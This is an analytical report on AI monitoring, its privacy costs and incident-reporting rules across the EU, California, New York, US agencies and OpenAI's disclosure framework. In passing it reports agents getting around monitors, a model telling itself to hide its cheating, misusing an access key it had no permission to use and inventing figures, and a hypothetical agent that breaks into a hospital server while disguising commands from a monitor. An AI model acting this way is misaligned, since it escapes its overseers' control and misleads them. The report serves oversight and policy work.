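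Surveillance can do harm even if nobody misuses the records. A person who expects a stranger to read a conversation may not ask about a symptom, an abusive partner or a crime they regret. Neither the companies nor Rao and colleagues estimate how often this happens, and it would be hard to measure because there is no record of the conversations people avoid. But the effect is plausible, and it would fall on the people with the most to hide, who aren't necessarily doing anything wrong.

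Stored text can also leak, and the longer an organisation keeps it, the more damage a theft of the whole store can do. With steady traffic, a one-year store holds about twelve times as much as a 30-day store. The risk can also come from inside the organisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained access to hundreds of the company's stored secrets.

Developers reply first that they can study groups instead of individuals. Clio, for example, shows analysts only grouped summaries. Such summaries are of little help in detecting incidents, where the aim is often to find one person or session.

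Another reply is that software screens conversations first and people rarely read them. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations that the company retains from business customers under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open some of them, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. This protects most users, but how well it does so depends on the false positive rate. If a service screens 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flags 0.05% of them, human reviewers can open 50,000 innocent conversations a day.

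Even if an organisation removes human readers altogether, someone still has to correct the monitor's mistakes. A customer appealing against one of OpenAI's decisions can choose to share the relevant text, so someone who was wrongly flagged may have to give up the privacy that the system was supposed to protect.

Deleting chats quickly reduces the damage from leaks, but developers often keep flagged material for longer. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its classifiers flag them as violating its policy, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Users whose chats are flagged by mistake are therefore much less protected. A developer could reduce this harm by deleting flagged text as soon as a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it.

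These replies are more convincing for some kinds of monitoring than for others. Scoring a request as it passes and then discarding it adds little to the privacy risk, and zero-retention contracts already allow it. Storing text for a month needs a better justification. The danger of attacks spread over many requests justifies it for the most capable models, but this argument is much weaker for a model that could give an attacker little help. Anthropic's policy follows this distinction by requiring retention only for its most capable models.

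Customers also have to trust that the protections work as described. When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that nobody outside the company could yet check the claim that the system finds patterns without any employee reading the text. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper that lets experts examine the design, but they would need access to the running system to check that it matches.

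## What must be reported, and can outsiders check?

Developers keep most of their monitoring records private, so outsiders usually learn of an incident only if the developer reports it or someone affected complains. Laws in the European Union and California now require some reports, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws mostly cover severe harm, and the reports go to officials instead of the public.

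### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures could affect the whole European market. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires developers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

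The article doesn't give a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets these deadlines:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

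The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, notes that the developer must report on a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible, without waiting for proof. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, the report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

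The code also commits developers to look for problems by monitoring their models after release, following news reports, research and incident databases, and giving customers and third parties a way to report incidents. But it doesn't set a minimum share of traffic to monitor or a minimum recall, so a developer could probably comply with a much weaker system than OpenAI's four layers.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There has been little time to see how strictly the Commission will interpret them.

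### Europe's postponed rules for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 72, which contains the most explicit monitoring duty in the laws discussed here, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, with deadlines ranging from 2 to 15 days.

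The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these reports, which it hopes will let authorities act in time and make high-risk systems more transparent. But legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether the rules apply also depends on what a system is used for, so a very capable coding agent might never fall under them, while a simple tool that ranks job applicants would.

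### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
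- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. It is the only one that covers misalignment before anyone is harmed, but the bar for reporting is high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with this law, sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that lies about removing a monitor has clearly deceived its developer, but the developer could argue that the lie did not make such a disaster materially more likely.

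Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

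Neither state requires developers to monitor production traffic. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor traffic, the state can therefore enforce that promise. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, so those that make fewer assessments have less to report.

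This approach works only if companies make specific promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Many important commitments contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make a violation hard to prove.

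The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that copied the best practice from each of the others would score 54%, so the companies could commit to considerably more than they do.

### Reporting what a monitor finds

| Rules | Recipient | Deadline | Duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for general-purpose models | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2–15 days | Yes, without a minimum standard |
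| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | National authorities | 2–15 days | Yes, under a written plan |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Only what the developer promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only what the developer promises |

If developers must report incidents but don't have to monitor for them, they can benefit from not looking. Suppose two developers each have 100 reportable incidents a year, and one detects 80 of them while the other detects 10. If both report everything they find, the developer that monitors less appears eight times safer.

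Regulators could avoid this by requiring developers to report their monitors' coverage and estimated recall alongside the number of incidents. If the careless developer disclosed a recall of 10%, a regulator could estimate that its 10 reports represent about 100 incidents. That estimate would be only as good as the random sample used to measure recall, so outsiders should be able to check how the developer drew the sample.

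Developers also have a practical reason to monitor before anything goes wrong. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, the Commission believes that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a developer learns about it. A developer that starts collecting evidence after an incident may be unable to establish the root cause, which its report must include.

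### Voluntary practices from US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are aimed particularly at unreleased systems with reduced safeguards. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

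The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's restrictions or oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. Unlike most of the laws above, these definitions don't require anyone to be harmed, so they are much better suited to reporting misalignment.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the recommendations. Operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They should keep logs that agents can't alter, and assume that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitor. After an incident, they should have people and models from a different family than the one involved check the key facts. This would address the concern about OpenAI using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate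 an attack in which Sol had taken part. Before restarting, operators should confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The practices also ask operators to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, and to share incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish reporting from sharing. Reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying incident, while sharing is a continuing exchange that helps everyone prevent the next one. Near-misses are well suited to sharing, since companies can learn from them before anyone is harmed.

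The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, criticises the practices in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for addressing developers and leaving out the organisations their agents harm. He says that about half of the roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached outside parties that were not training or evaluating such an agent at the time. He also objects that the document's definition excludes agents that hackers have hijacked with planted instructions, and that its monitoring advice leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this subject, but the gaps follow from the document's definitions and scope.

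A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA. The bill was still in committee in October.

### OpenAI's misalignment reports

OpenAI had its own reasons to write disclosure rules. In spring 2026, its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German-language wiki. The company knew about the posts but didn't disclose them until Reuters reported the case in September. OpenAI said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. It had also acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders made them public, such as an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems.

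On 16 September the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
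| Complex, or may involve third parties | None |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident would have been on the track with no target date, so the public would have had no promised date for the most serious case so far. An open-ended investigation is understandable when the facts are unclear, but a company could still commit to a short first notice and add details later, as the EU code requires for reports to officials.

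OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model used the summaries that let agents continue long tasks to instruct itself to ignore OpenAI's rules and hide its cheating. In another, a model searched for financial figures with an exposed access key it had no permission to use, and made up figures when it couldn't find them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also describes agents that used a software repository as a message board, much as they had before the Hugging Face attack.

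These reports show how long disclosure took before the framework existed. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered the altered summaries on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the misuse of the access key on 25 May, 114 days before. On the same day in May, it discovered that a model had uploaded a file about lakes to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be the upload that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, nobody noticed it for about seven months. Publication targets do not shorten such a delay, because employees can flag a case only after someone has found it.

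Since then, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways and that agents weakened its monitoring. But published cases are a small fraction of the total. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got around monitors and safeguards. Most came from internal safety tests and had caused no known harm, so the number is weak evidence of how often deployed models misbehave.

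### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer subject to all these laws lets its staff use a coding agent based on a model it has already released. On 1 March 2027 the agent leaves its sandbox, breaks into a German hospital's server and copies patient records. It disguises its commands to get them past a monitor. Nobody is hurt. Another monitor detects the breach, and staff confirm it the same day.

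| Rules | Would the developer have to report it? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 6 March |
| New York | Only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Department of Financial Services | 4 March |
| California | On the same condition | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March |
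| US agencies' practices | No, but they recommend it | The hospital, NIST and the NSA | No fixed date |
| A framework like OpenAI's | The company decides | The public | No fixed date |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems would not apply, both because of their start date and because a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system.

Small changes to the story would change these duties. If the breach put patients in imminent danger, the developer might have to alert a Californian authority by 2 March. If a hacker had planted the agent's instructions, the breach would no longer be a control incident under the US practices, but it would still be a cybersecurity breach in Europe. If the agent had instead filled an abandoned website with posts, probably none of the laws would require a report. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's categories.

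If the developer's monitors had missed the break-in and the hospital had discovered it in June, the deadlines would have started in June, and the developer would have met them all despite a three-month delay.

### What outsiders can check

Public incident databases are the easiest source to use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news reports. The Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework where possible. A database built from news misses cases that no journalist has heard of, which probably include most misbehaviour inside companies. It is therefore useful for learning what kinds of incident occur, but not how often.

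The victims' own records are better evidence for a particular case. When an agent logs in to another organisation's server, the server creates a log that neither the agent nor its developer controls. The Mitiga co-founder recommends keeping these logs long enough to be useful, since OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. An organisation that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none to compare with OpenAI's account.

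Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's documents. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models and broadly agreed with the conclusion, but disputed parts of the argument. Such reviews can expose weak reasoning and missing evidence, but they can't establish that a company does what it has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores have this limit.

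Outsiders can learn more when they have access to a company's records. OpenAI let METR and Redwood test its monitoring, and only with that access could they find that some Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

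An embedded evaluator could draw a random sample of unflagged sessions, estimate the monitors' recall, and check whether anyone had switched a monitor off. These are the checks outsiders need most and can't do from published reports. The value of these checks would depend on the evaluator's terms. The evaluator should choose the sessions, have access to logs that the company's agents can't edit, and be free to publish criticism. A company that can end the arrangement at any time has considerable influence over what the evaluator writes.

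### Linking incidents to use

Even complete incident reports would leave out how much people use each system, so a government couldn't compare incident rates from the reports alone. Suppose it receives 30 reports about AI agents in hospitals and 10 about agents in banks. If hospitals ran 60 million sessions and banks ran 2 million, the agents in banks caused incidents ten times as often, at 5 per million sessions compared with 0.5 in hospitals.

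Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argue in a *Position* paper that governments should collect and connect both kinds of information. The combined data would cover where organisations have integrated models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. For example, a government could compare what monitors find in models' chains of thought with long-term data on AI use and harm in one industry. The aim is to gather evidence about which uses cause which effects, because neither kind of data can provide it alone.

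The proposal would also give regulators a reason to inspect a developer's monitoring if that developer reports far fewer incidents than a similar one with similar traffic. The main difficulty is that developers, cloud hosts and customers each hold part of the data, and much of it is private. Governments could begin by collecting totals, such as the number of agent sessions in each industry, because nobody would have to hand over conversations.

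### Why developers limit disclosure

A detailed incident report could show attackers which weakness an agent exploited, or reveal details of a customer's business. These are good reasons for developers to delay or remove some details, but they rarely justify hiding that an incident occurred. A developer can tell officials and the affected party immediately, and publish the technical details after everyone has fixed the weakness.

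Another concern is that a candid account of a failure may help someone sue. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. In the United States, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to have counsel direct some investigations so that they can keep the findings privileged. This may be sensible for each company, but it could prevent others from learning what went wrong. Legislators could reduce the conflict by limiting how courts may use voluntary reports of near-misses, in which nobody was harmed.

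OpenAI also warns that individual reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. Readers could mistake six odd cases for a trend, or assume that the company that discloses the most is the most dangerous. Companies can best address this by also publishing rates, along with the amount of traffic examined and an estimate of what the monitors missed. This would also answer the objection that companies can't write a report on each of tens of thousands of minor cases.

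The argument that a new case need not be reported because it resembles an old one is weaker, since repetition is evidence that an earlier fix failed or that the behaviour is common. In the wiki case, using this argument also meant that OpenAI judged for itself whether the public already knew enough. OpenAI now says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.
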